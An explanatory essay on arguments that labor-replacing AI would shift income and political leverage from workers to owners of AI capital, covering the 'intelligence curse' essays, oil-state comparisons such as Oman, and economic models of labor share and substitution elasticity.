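# Owners of AI capital as the main winners when labor loses its bargaining power

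## Wages, capital and bargaining power

Economists divide a country's income into what people earn by working and what they earn by owning things. Since late 2024, several writers have argued that artificial intelligence will shift nearly all of that income to owners. They start from labor-replacing AI, which does nearly all paid mental and physical work better or more cheaply than people do. Once such AI exists, they argue, employers would have little reason to pay for human work. The money would go to whoever owns AI capital: the chips, data centers, power supply, robots and trained models, and the shares and other claims on their returns. Most people would then lose their influence along with their wages, and the owners would gain that influence.

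Most of this argument appears in four texts. On 28 December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) Laine worried that societies would lose their incentive to care about people and that existing powers would become more entrenched. In January 2025 Luke Drago named the problem in *The Intelligence Curse* and compared it to oil wealth. Drago and Laine then wrote a longer series together, also called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). When Laine announced it on 24 April 2025, he said that most of it was new and that the older essays had been heavily reworked. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about what happens to inequality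 if full automation is added to the French economist Thomas Piketty's account of inherited wealth.

### How a country's income divides

Whatever a country produces and sells becomes somebody's income. *What remains scarce after AGI*, a conversation with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell (2026), gives the customary rough split, with about 60 percent going to wages and most of the rest to people who own machines, land and claims on companies. The part paid for work is called the labor share, and the part paid to owners is called the capital share. The two add up to the whole, so one can rise only if the other falls.

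Trammell and Patel use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labor, including the scissors in a barber shop, microchips, houses in Kansas City and land in Montana. Money can buy these things, but capital includes more than money. Laine later added a note to his essay because many readers thought he was writing only about money. The capital share includes both the ordinary return on useful equipment and any profit a firm earns only because it has no competitors. A rising capital share is therefore weak evidence by itself that machines are doing more of the work.

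The labor and capital shares classify income rather than people, and many people receive both kinds. A nurse with a pension fund lives on wages now and on capital income later. Here, "ownership class" means the people who would live mainly from returns on capital. The term doesn't specify how many people that is, since some authors have a few founders in mind and others a large minority of households.

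Statisticians divide income between labor and capital in different ways. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labor share at 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 percent of US output, and excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households. Self-employed people's income mixes pay for work with profit, so the bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. The Commerce Department's measure compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. It stood at 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which leaves 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received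 less than half.

Two sources can therefore report labor shares of 60 and 50 percent without disagreeing about the facts. Changes within a single series are more informative. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the U.S. labor share at 52.8 percent, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000. That is a large fall, but much of it predates capable AI. A GDN Online report from August 2026 describes a decline over decades and attributes it partly to weaker unions and globalization. The figures show that the labor share can fall a long way in a rich country, but not that AI caused the fall.

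### Pay, share and leverage

Workers' wages, their share of total income, and what they can obtain by refusing to cooperate are different things, though discussions of AI and work often conflate them. The example of a small bakery shows how they differ.

Suppose the bakery's owner does none of the baking. After all costs except wages, the bakery has 250 a day, of which the staff get 150 and she keeps 100. If the staff stop work, she loses her 100. She would give up 99 a day to keep them, but she would close if they demanded 101 more. Their bargaining power, meaning what they can obtain because she would lose if they withheld their cooperation, is therefore at most 100 a day.

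Now suppose new ovens raise the daily sum to 400, and the staff's pay rises to 200. Later, a company offers to rent out a machine that does all the baking equally well for 200 a day.

| | To divide each day | Wages | Labor share | Owner's daily loss if staff stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 250 | 150 | 60% | 100 |
| With new ovens | 400 | 200 | 50% | 200 |
| With a machine for rent at 200 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 0 |

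The ovens raise wages by a third and lower the labor share, and they also double what the staff could demand, because a stoppage now costs the owner more. The offer of the machine changes neither pay nor the labor share on the day it arrives, but the staff can no longer press the owner for concessions, even though they bake as well as before. If they walk out, she rents the machine and loses nothing. If the machine rented for 230, they could still hold out for up to 30 more, but if the price later fell to 50, they would have to accept 50 or leave.

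The ceiling on wages is only an upper limit, and what workers actually get also depends on their bargaining power. Staff lose their wages during a stoppage, and an owner with savings can often wait longer than a baker with a mortgage. A baker who is easy to replace has little leverage alone, so it matters whether workers can act together. Scarce skills can also give workers leverage, even without a union. Drago gives the example of Silicon Valley, where companies competing for programmers offered stock options, free meals and even laundry. A laundry service may stop an engineer from leaving, even though few people think it raises revenue much.

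In the United States, too, pay has risen while labor's share of income has fallen. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay in US business rose 10.1 percent after inflation between 2017 and 2025, while output per hour rose 18.1 percent. Labor costs per unit of output rose 22.9 percent and the price of that output rose 27.3 percent, so labor's share of each dollar of output fell by about 3.5 percent. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, real hourly pay also fell, by 0.3 percent, and the bureau's *Business Sector* series (2026) shows that the labor share fell 1.8 percent, or roughly one percentage point.

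None of these series measures bargaining power directly. The labor share can fall because workers lose bargaining power, as in the explanation based on declining unions, but it can also fall because an industry that employs few people does well for a decade. People also have leverage outside work. Drago counts votes as a source of leverage alongside economic output, and Trammell and Patel write that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. It is unclear how much leverage these other sources would give people if AI took away the leverage they get from their work.

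### Owning, controlling and measuring

A share in a company normally carries both cash-flow rights, which are a claim to part of the profits, and control rights, which are the power to choose the directors and decide what the firm does. Company founders have become good at separating the two. If a founder keeps a tenth of the shares, and her shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, she receives 10 percent of the profits and casts about 53 percent of the votes.

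In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use, and an owner earns it because rivals cannot supply the same thing. Suppose a data center must bring in $10 million a year to cover its power, upkeep and the return its owners could get elsewhere. If it brings in $25 million because no competitor can get equally good chips, the extra $15 million is rent, which will shrink once competitors can get them. Drago uses the word more loosely, for income that a state or company draws from oil or AI without needing many people to produce it.

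The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If a tenth of the population owned everything in equal parts, it would be 0.9. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for US wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Ownership is already much more unequal than income has been in any country on record, and wages are a large part of the reason income is more equal.

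### The chain from wages to political control

To get from a machine that bakes bread to a society that its owners govern takes several steps. Written out, they are:

1. Work loses its price: AI does most jobs for less than people could live on, and employers stop paying people to do them.
2. Capital income grows, because the money that used to go out as wages now reaches the owners of capital.
3. A particular group owns that capital.
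4. The group keeps it, through market upheavals, taxes and inheritance.
5. Ownership gives the group command of the firms.
6. Command of the firms gives it political control.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Wages may hold up if AI leaves even a few necessary tasks to people, and Trammell and Patel accept that the labor share could rise in that case. Competition between AI companies may pass most of the savings on to customers, including people who still earn wages. If every citizen owned an equal share of the capital, incomes would be equal even if all income went to capital. Heirs may squander fortunes. Shareholders may collect dividends for decades while managers make all the decisions. A government that answers to voters may tax or break up even the richest firm in the world.

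The outcome also depends on which step in the chain fails. If wages vanished but everybody owned a good portfolio, the result would be strange but hardly a tragedy. If a small class owned nearly everything but could not shape the law in its favor, society could still tax that class heavily and pay everyone else an income. Concentrated ownership of capital produces very unequal incomes only if capital earns a large share of national income. Trammell and Patel give the example of carrots. Two private companies grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this does almost nothing to income inequality because carrots earn such a tiny part of national income. They add that concentrated ownership of capital, unlike that of carrot production, would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power even if capital earned little.

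Long chains of claims also deserve some suspicion, because several fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely conclusion. If each of six steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 26 percent chance. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has good estimates for the individual steps.

Not every author's argument needs all six steps. Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme income inequality needs only the first four, and they think a democracy could keep control of the state after most work has lost its value. Drago argues that citizens can lose out even if no owner captures the government, because a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to spend on schools. The steps can also reinforce one another. Owners who gain political control can write tax laws that let them keep their capital, so if political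 capture is likely, taxes are less likely to disperse their fortunes.

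## What the essays on capital and the intelligence curse argue

Laine thinks money will matter more once AGI arrives, whereas many people who expect AGI think it will stop mattering. He assumes that AI will replace human labor and makes two claims about what follows. First, people who hold a lot of capital when such AI arrives will keep a permanent lead over everyone else. Second, governments and companies will have less reason to care how everyone else fares. The claims rest on different premises, so a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

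### Turning money into talent

Laine observes that first-rate work, unlike a factory, is surprisingly hard to buy. An employer who doesn't know a field struggles to tell who is good at it. Good people are rare, and those with the credentials to prove it are rarer. Many of the best also want something other than money. A great mathematician may care mostly about elegance, and a founder who believes in her mission would probably make a poor employee. Venture capitalists therefore pay high prices for a stake in the work of a few talented people with little cash.

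Labor-replacing AI would change this because anyone can copy software. If the best researcher in a field is a program, everyone who can pay for the chips can use it without searching through thousands of applicants. Competition between copies would push the price down. The program also wouldn't hold out for more interesting work. In the version of the essay that Drago and Laine published together, a genius AI mathematician proves dull software code correct without complaint. Laine admits that judging AI systems may stay difficult, since even specialists in testing them have trouble. But a buyer has to judge a model only once, rather than judging every new hire as an employer does.

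Laine compared two rocket companies to show that it is hard to turn money into results today. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion, and Elon Musk founded SpaceX two years later. Laine wrote that SpaceX far outperformed Blue Origin, even though Blue Origin had much better funding for most of its history and almost as many employees (11,000 against 13,000). A reader replied that SpaceX has never had less money than Blue Origin, although more of SpaceX's money may have come with conditions. Drago and Laine left the comparison out of their 2025 version. The general point doesn't depend on it, since the prices investors pay for tiny start-ups already suggest that money alone doesn't produce results.

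Another reader argued that large companies often lose to upstarts with far less capital, and asked why AI would change that. The example was Google, which had invented the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, ran its own data centers and designed its own chips, yet trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Someone else replied that OpenAI was not a typical underdog, since it had Microsoft's backing and a valuation of about $150 billion, and that Google had nearly caught up.

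Laine answered that incumbents lose for reasons AI would remove. They hire and promote badly, but capable AIs would be easy to find. They also have bureaucracy and slow communication, which AI systems might largely avoid. If AI also gets more capable the more computing power its owner can afford, the richest company would have the most capable AI workers. He imagined Google watching the web for any start-up that made money from software, copying the product at once and selling it to Google's existing customers. At present, that would take up too much of its engineers' time.

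This is a reasonable account of why start-ups might struggle, but a weaker one of why today's rich would stay on top. Once anyone can rent excellent engineers, as Laine says in the same reply, engineering no longer sets one firm apart from another. The advantage goes to the owners of things that are still hard to copy, who may not be the people who are rich now. One reader asked what would happen to equal investments made today in a savings account, a nuclear power plant, a maker of nuts and bolts, and a recruitment agency. The reader expected the power plant to do well, because AI needs electricity, and declared the recruitment agency "toast." Laine replied that the agency could always recruit people to help improve AI, as one such company had already done. All four investments count as capital in his sense, so an investor who accepts that capital will gain on labor still doesn't know which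 capital to hold.

### Fewer ways up

Laine argues that if money buys talent directly, talented people without money lose their usual way of getting power. He thinks founding a company has become easier because AI tools let small teams do more, but with labor-replacing AI, a venture fund could launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups without human founders. He also thinks human achievement in the hard sciences would probably end within a few years, since AI improves fastest where a computer can easily check the answer.

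Laine is less sure whether people will still be able to gain influence through ideas. John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek owed their influence more to the worldviews they promoted than to their technical economics, and promoting a worldview takes moral judgment. It is hard to predict how readers would treat such work from a machine. But Laine suspects that great intellectuals stood out because genius was rare, and that nobody would stand out if AI produced ideologies in large numbers. He adds that few people have built careers on military conquest since Napoleon.

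Laine expects politics to be among the least affected routes, because most people want a human in office and politicians set the rules. He treats this as a small qualification, but it is arguably a large one, because capital owners' lead isn't permanent if elected outsiders can tax it away. So Laine also needs to show that governments won't redistribute much even where they could.

### Why the lead might be permanent

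For this Laine relies on *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel's book about inequality. Scheidel attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever to deliberate political choice. Laine adds that countries racing to make the best use of AI will be trying to attract the owners of capital, which makes it a bad time to raise taxes on them. He concedes that people without jobs would have plenty of time for politics, and that a new movement might spread quickly.

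Laine gives only weak reasons to trust the book's sobering history. He writes that the book has survived its critiques fairly well, "at least per the author." Its examples also come from societies where most people had to work for a living, and nobody knows how voters would behave if most of them lost their wages at about the same time.

If these premises hold, a family's wealth at the moment of automation permanently fixes its social rank. In Laine's best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. Everyone receives income from AI, as Norwegians do from oil, but people can pursue their ambitions only in local social games. Grand families would trace their importance to an uncle on OpenAI's technical staff, as feudal families traced theirs to an ancestor who had fought at Bosworth Field. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form a hereditary aristocracy with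 almost unchecked power, and everyone else accepts it, much as most peasants accepted feudalism. Laine also mentions an extreme case in which humanity dies out because competition rewards spending on AI over spending on people.

Some readers doubted that such rapid change could lead to such a static society. One wrote that Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of the Gilded Age had all wrongly believed their systems would last. Another expected AI systems to participate in society with goals of their own while humans lived rather like retirees, which would make the ranking of human families matter less.

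In response to the historical examples, Laine argues that earlier upheavals were good for ambitious outsiders because new industries needed their work, whereas AI would not need it. Drago and Laine add an example about metals from a study of how states compete. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron could equip whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Technology can therefore strengthen a few people as easily as it can unseat them. But the example is poor evidence that the same few stay on top, because the charioteers lost their place when iron arrived.

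The claim about a permanent lead thus depends most on the premises that governments won't redistribute and that today's fortunes consist of assets that will still be valuable after automation. The claim that money will buy talent explains why people without capital fall behind, but not why the ranking among those who start ahead persists.

### Comfort, savings and power

Other readers accepted the inequality and asked why it would matter. Laine himself says that people's material comfort isn't at risk if AI makes the world rich enough. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, or grew roughly 70,000-fold, 1 percent of it could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take eight years if the wealth doubled every six months. One critic expected planets to cost what houses cost today, and saw little difference between owning a whole planet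 and owning half of one.

Laine replied with a common assumption in economics, that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If well-being is the natural logarithm of dollars spent per day, someone on $1 a day scores 0, someone on $1,000 scores about 7, and the owner of a galaxy, with perhaps 10^30 dollars a day, scores 69. Doubling the budget adds 0.69 in every case. The galaxy's owner therefore has as much reason to want a second galaxy as a moderately wealthy person today has to want double their income.

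The formula implies that going from $1,000 a day to a galaxy adds nine times as much well-being as going from $1 a day to $1,000. One reader observed that most people think a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 a year does more for someone than a rise from $1 billion to $2 billion. Anyone who agrees should reject the formula. Another reader defended Laine by arguing that no sum of money could buy an iPhone in 1990, and that new products may again give wealth uses nobody can picture yet. That would give people a reason to want more wealth, but it wouldn't make a comfortable person poor.

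Much of the debate concerned personal savings. One critic explained that people who say money won't matter after AGI often mean only that saving now to spend later is a bad plan. The savings might not survive a war or a command economy. Money can also do more to influence AI now, when it competes with billions of dollars, than later, when it will compete with nearly all the wealth in the world. Laine largely agreed. He had never recommended hoarding, and his essay warns that he will be sad if anyone reads it and takes a job in quantitative finance.

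The note he added to the essay corrects another misreading besides the one about money. Many readers understandably thought his main concern was inequality between people, but it was humanity's collective position and the chance of social change. Reviewing the essay about a year later, he wrote that most of the discussion had still been about savings and inequality, while he had been writing about power, ambition and progress. He thought "AGI entrenches capital and reduces dynamism in society" might have been a better title. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also places the later series in a section on unemployment and concentration of wealth, although its summary rightly mentions democracy and civil liberties.

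Abundance is a weaker reply when the concern is power. People who are comfortable but have no leverage depend on the goodwill of whoever provides for them, and the provider can withdraw it. Drago and Laine add that greed and competition between states have no natural limit, and they cite the recent rise in geopolitical tension at a time of record wealth.

### From useful workers to the intelligence curse

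Laine gives three reasons why governments look after their citizens. Enlightenment ideas made individual welfare matter more, and growth and technology made help affordable. Governments also had a selfish motive, because an industrial state needs skilled workers and a prosperous middle class to buy what those workers make. AI would make help much cheaper, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict, but it would remove most of the selfish motive. Democracy also gives citizens some power over the state. Laine calls it the best thing in their favor but notes that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

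Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to firms. In their example, an AI system does a junior analyst's work somewhat faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the analyst costs. The firm slows its hiring, then uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs. Later systems replace the middle managers, and eventually the board may decide that even the chief executive is slowing things down. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement and admit that the last stage is the most speculative. Competition drives the process because a firm that keeps its staff out of kindness has higher costs than its rivals.

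The intelligence curse is that once states and companies earn nothing from people, they have no financial reason to invest in them. A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that this demand won't help if the state has lost its incentive to fund schools.

AI companies would meanwhile become the new rent collectors. Nearly every business would need their systems, so they could take a cut of nearly all economic activity. They could also enter their customers' industries. The size of the cut would depend on how hard AI companies compete with one another, which Drago and Laine don't work out. Governments would then rely on taxes from these companies and from others that use AI.

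A reader of Laine's essay asked how the economy could grow if wages were heading to zero, since growth depends on consumer spending. Drago and Laine answer that the customers needn't be ordinary people. For example, a power company could sell electricity to a data center, which sells AI services to a robot maker, which sells robots to the power company. Cafe chains and marketing firms would close, while landlords and energy companies would do better than ever. All this production would still have to serve someone's purposes, and Drago and Laine suggest it would serve those of the owners and of states, such as a colony on Mars, control of territory, or private pleasure.

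Such an economy is coherent, because it needs buyers with money but not many of them. Ordinary people drop out only if they have no other income, so a government could bring the cafes back by paying everyone a basic income. Drago and Laine fear that competition would prevent this, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. The best objection comes from Laine, who allowed in the debate under his earlier essay that a fairly trivial fraction of the future economy might be enough for human prosperity. A country that spent 1 percent of a vastly larger economy on its people could use the other 99 percent to compete. Its disadvantage would be small, though it could add up over a very long competition.

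### What oil states show

Drago and Laine take their main evidence from rentier states, which get more of their income from oil or minerals than from taxing their citizens' work. Researchers have found that such states often suffer a "resource curse," but they define it differently. The Econbrowser guest post *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* describes an economic version, in which commodity exports crowd out manufacturing, and a political one, in which a government that controls oil doesn't need to raise taxes and so doesn't need to foster democracy. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support the crowding-out argument. Drago and Laine rely on the political version, so this objection does little to weaken their case.

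One difficulty with the political version is that its proposed warning sign would not distinguish Norway from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of Congo's. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets look like these. But Norway and Congo depend on resources to about the same degree, even though Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen and nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

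Drago and Laine attribute the difference to Norway having a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader of their announcement objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the broader research. Drago and Laine replied by quoting more history, including that of nineteenth-century Peru, where income from guano let the government put off building a modern tax system.

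The essays also use a better-matched pair, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Eibl and Hertog (2023) compared in *From Rents to Welfare*. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades afterward, and both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), a later paper in favor of taxing AI use, overlooks this contrast and names Oman alongside Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

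Oil alone did not make Oman's government generous to its people. Oman struck oil in the mid-1960s, but in 1968 Sultan Said still gave 75 percent of his budget to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. Meanwhile, a regional rebellion had grown into a Marxist movement that aimed to take over the whole country. The sultan's son Qaboos believed that only development could prevent a revolution, and in July 1970 he deposed his father with British support. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and schools increased from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil income was large enough for Qaboos to expand the army as well.

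Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. They compared oil-rich countries that faced a mass movement against the central government with estimates of how those countries would have developed without one. Over the following 15 years, access to health care and education became more equal in the threatened countries, and secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher. They found no consistent gains in countries without much oil, or where the rebels wanted to secede. Left-wing movements seem to have produced the effect, perhaps because they demanded redistribution. Governments in all these groups of countries became more repressive.

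These results support Laine's view that rulers treat people well when people have some leverage over them. They give less support to the simpler idea that non-labor income leads to neglect. Eibl and Hertog expect on theoretical grounds that an unthreatened oil ruler will steal and neglect the population, and Drago and Laine quote them saying so, but Eibl and Hertog didn't test whether unthreatened rulers with oil provide less welfare than rulers without it. Most earlier studies found worse health and education in resource-rich states. Eibl and Hertog warn, however, that many of these studies compared oil states with countries of similar income, which makes oil states look worse than they should because oil inflates their income. The few studies that tried to avoid this problem found that resources improved people's lives.

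Drago and Laine doubt that citizens could repeat Oman's path once AI does the work. They argue that a ruler who gives in to a threat still has no economic reason to care about people and may return to repression later. Oman does not fit this argument well, because the state has kept providing generous services since its left-wing movements virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programs tend to last partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around.

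That safeguard works only while opponents can still rally, and Drago and Laine have a stronger argument on this point. They expect AI to let a state detect almost every serious threat early, and autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. If they are right, a government could stop supporting its people without fear of revolt. They conclude that only democracies are likely to escape the curse.

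Another critic thought Drago and Laine were focusing on the wrong threat, because economic pressure works slowly and a coup, propaganda or lobbying could end popular control much sooner. They replied that coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs most people. Both sides assume that people can lose control of the state. The claim about incentives requires that work be most people's main source of leverage, and that neither votes nor the threat of revolt can make up for losing it. It doesn't require that money buy talent or that today's rich stay rich.

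## How income moves from wages to capital

The forecasts of Laine, Drago, Trammell and Patel all depend on a large rise in capital's share of income. Adding more machines doesn't guarantee that. If each new machine makes existing machines less valuable and workers more valuable, the share going to owners as a group can fall. The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines and how many jobs machines can do.

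### When capital piles up

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital. Suppose wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of using machines. The elasticity is 2 if firms respond by using 20 percent more machinery per worker, and 0.5 if they use only 5 percent more.

The same number governs what happens when owners accumulate capital first and prices adjust afterward. Call the elasticity s. Firms will take on 1 percent more capital per worker only if the price of using it falls by about 1/s percent relative to wages. Owners then supply 1 percent more capital at a price 1/s percent lower, so their income changes by 1 − 1/s percent relative to workers' income. If s stays constant, this gives a formula:

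capital share ÷ labor share = c × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor, and c is a number that depends on technology.

Take a country where owners receive 40 percent of income, and let capital per worker grow tenfold while technology stays the same. The ratio of the two shares starts at 40/60, or 0.67. If s is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio grows by the square root of 10, to 2.1, and the capital share reaches 68 percent. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio shrinks to a tenth of what it was. If s is 1, the exponent is zero and the shares don't move. Assuming that competition pays workers and owners what they add to output, the full results are:

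| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wages | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 40% | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | × 0.25 |
| 2 | 68% | × 3.5 | × 1.9 | × 0.59 |

Wages rise in every row. With an elasticity of 2, labor's share drops from 60 to 32 percent, but each worker earns 86 percent more because output more than triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have ten times as much capital, but their total income from it falls by about three-quarters.

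### Piketty on the past and the future

Piketty argued that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been above 1 for centuries, so saving by the rich keeps pushing up capital's share of income. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about this. They compare the past to a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new oasis gets richer, but if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

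A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that in the United States, at least, capital does not substitute easily for labor. Studies of single firms and industries have found the same. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as expected if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1. Inventors also mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots. If capital could already replace labor freely, each advance in technology could also have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady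 for centuries.

Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France. Both had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century, and their capital shares fell, whereas an elasticity below 1 would have raised them. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite Rognlie, who argued in 2014 that capital and its share moved in opposite directions if you exclude housing and account properly for depreciation and prices.

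Trammell and Patel have the much stronger argument about the past, but their claim about the future needs separate support, because the old estimates come from a time when people had to run the machines. They expect the elasticity to rise above 1 when robots and computers can do all the work that now requires people. This could happen even if some jobs remain, provided that every human-made product has a machine-made alternative close enough that customers don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. That is an assumption about technology and taste, which estimates from 1961 to 2017 can't confirm or refute.

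More reassuring models have the same weakness. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is well above standard estimates. But labor-replacing AI would, by definition, push that elasticity beyond anything economists have measured. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), AI's share of income shrinks toward zero as AI becomes abundant, as long as people must direct it. Once AI can do all essential tasks alone, human work loses its share instead.

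### Automating one task at a time

The tenfold example kept technology fixed, but AI changes it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do tasks up to a certain complexity, and only people can do the rest. The formula's c then equals the automated share of tasks divided by the remaining share, all raised to the power 1/s, so c rises whenever machines become able to do more tasks.

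Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so adding machines without automating more tasks favors workers. At the start, machines can do about 61 percent of tasks and owners receive about a third of income. If machines become able to do 75 percent of tasks before anyone builds more of them, the owners' share rises to 66 percent in their model. Output rises 27 percent, but wages fall 35 percent because the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. If owners then build ten times as many machines, their share falls to 16 percent and wages rise to four times their starting level.

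Wages therefore depend on a race between automating tasks and building machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

- In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, as they roughly have in the past. Output grows about 2 percent a year and wages nearly keep up, indefinitely.
- In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
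- In the third, full automation takes five years, and the collapse comes after about three.
- In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse as before, but start growing again around year 9, when there are enough machines to make human labor scarce.

After wages collapse, a worker earns exactly what one more unit of capital would earn. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is 64 percent less than at the beginning. In the two full-automation cases, the economy ends up growing 18 percent a year, so a country could become much richer while its wages stayed at about a third of their old level.

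The fourth path matters for the claim that early owners keep a permanent lead because it shows that wages can recover from a collapse if automation stalls before the last tasks. A government that saw wages crash would have trouble telling which path the economy was on.

Automation can also lower the labor share quickly without wages falling on average. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the years up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, and they too set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. When AI takes over a task, the entire wage bill for that task moves to capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper. Customers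 then spend more of their budgets on the tasks people still do, because those have become relatively expensive, but this returns only some of the lost share to labor.

The average wage is still higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario the difference must be small, because the one-quarter fall in labor's share of output nearly cancels out the one-third rise in output. But pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been, while pay in all other jobs is 34 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the 34 percent figure depends on leaving rapid advances in robotics out of the model. They do not assign probabilities to any of the scenarios.

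### A wage tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that when computers can do any job given enough computing power, a worker's wage is set by the cost of the computing that would replace them. Suppose replacing a bookkeeper takes computing that costs $30,000 a year. No firm will pay her more than that. But computing is scarce, and hiring her frees $30,000 worth of it for other uses, so competition between firms pushes her pay up to about $30,000. Her wage is A × CEU, where A is what one unit of computing adds to output and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the number of units needed to replace her.

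Total output then equals A times the sum of all the computing in the economy and the computing equivalent of all the workers. People and computers now simply add to output, whereas before AGI each made the other more productive. If the workers are equivalent to 100 units of computing and computers supply another 100, workers earn half of all income. If computers later supply 9,900, workers earn 1 percent, though their wages haven't fallen. Restrepo assumes that computing grows without limit, so labor's share of income tends to zero.

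The bookkeeper's pay falls when computers get better at bookkeeping in particular. If software improves equally at every task, her pay stays the same, because replacing her takes less computing but each unit of computing also produces more, and the two effects cancel.

Labor's share of income might take a while to disappear. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at 10^21 operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of those computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take about 16 to 23 years to match the brains. Under the formula, labor's share could not fall to half before then. Computers may need much less capacity than a brain to do the same paid work, in which case the fall would come sooner.

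Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods or advancing science, from supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live performance. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but not without more bottleneck work. All bottleneck work eventually gets automated. If people alone could produce energy, the amount of energy would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it became profitable to use computers instead. People may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, but their wages for it stay below the cost of automating it.

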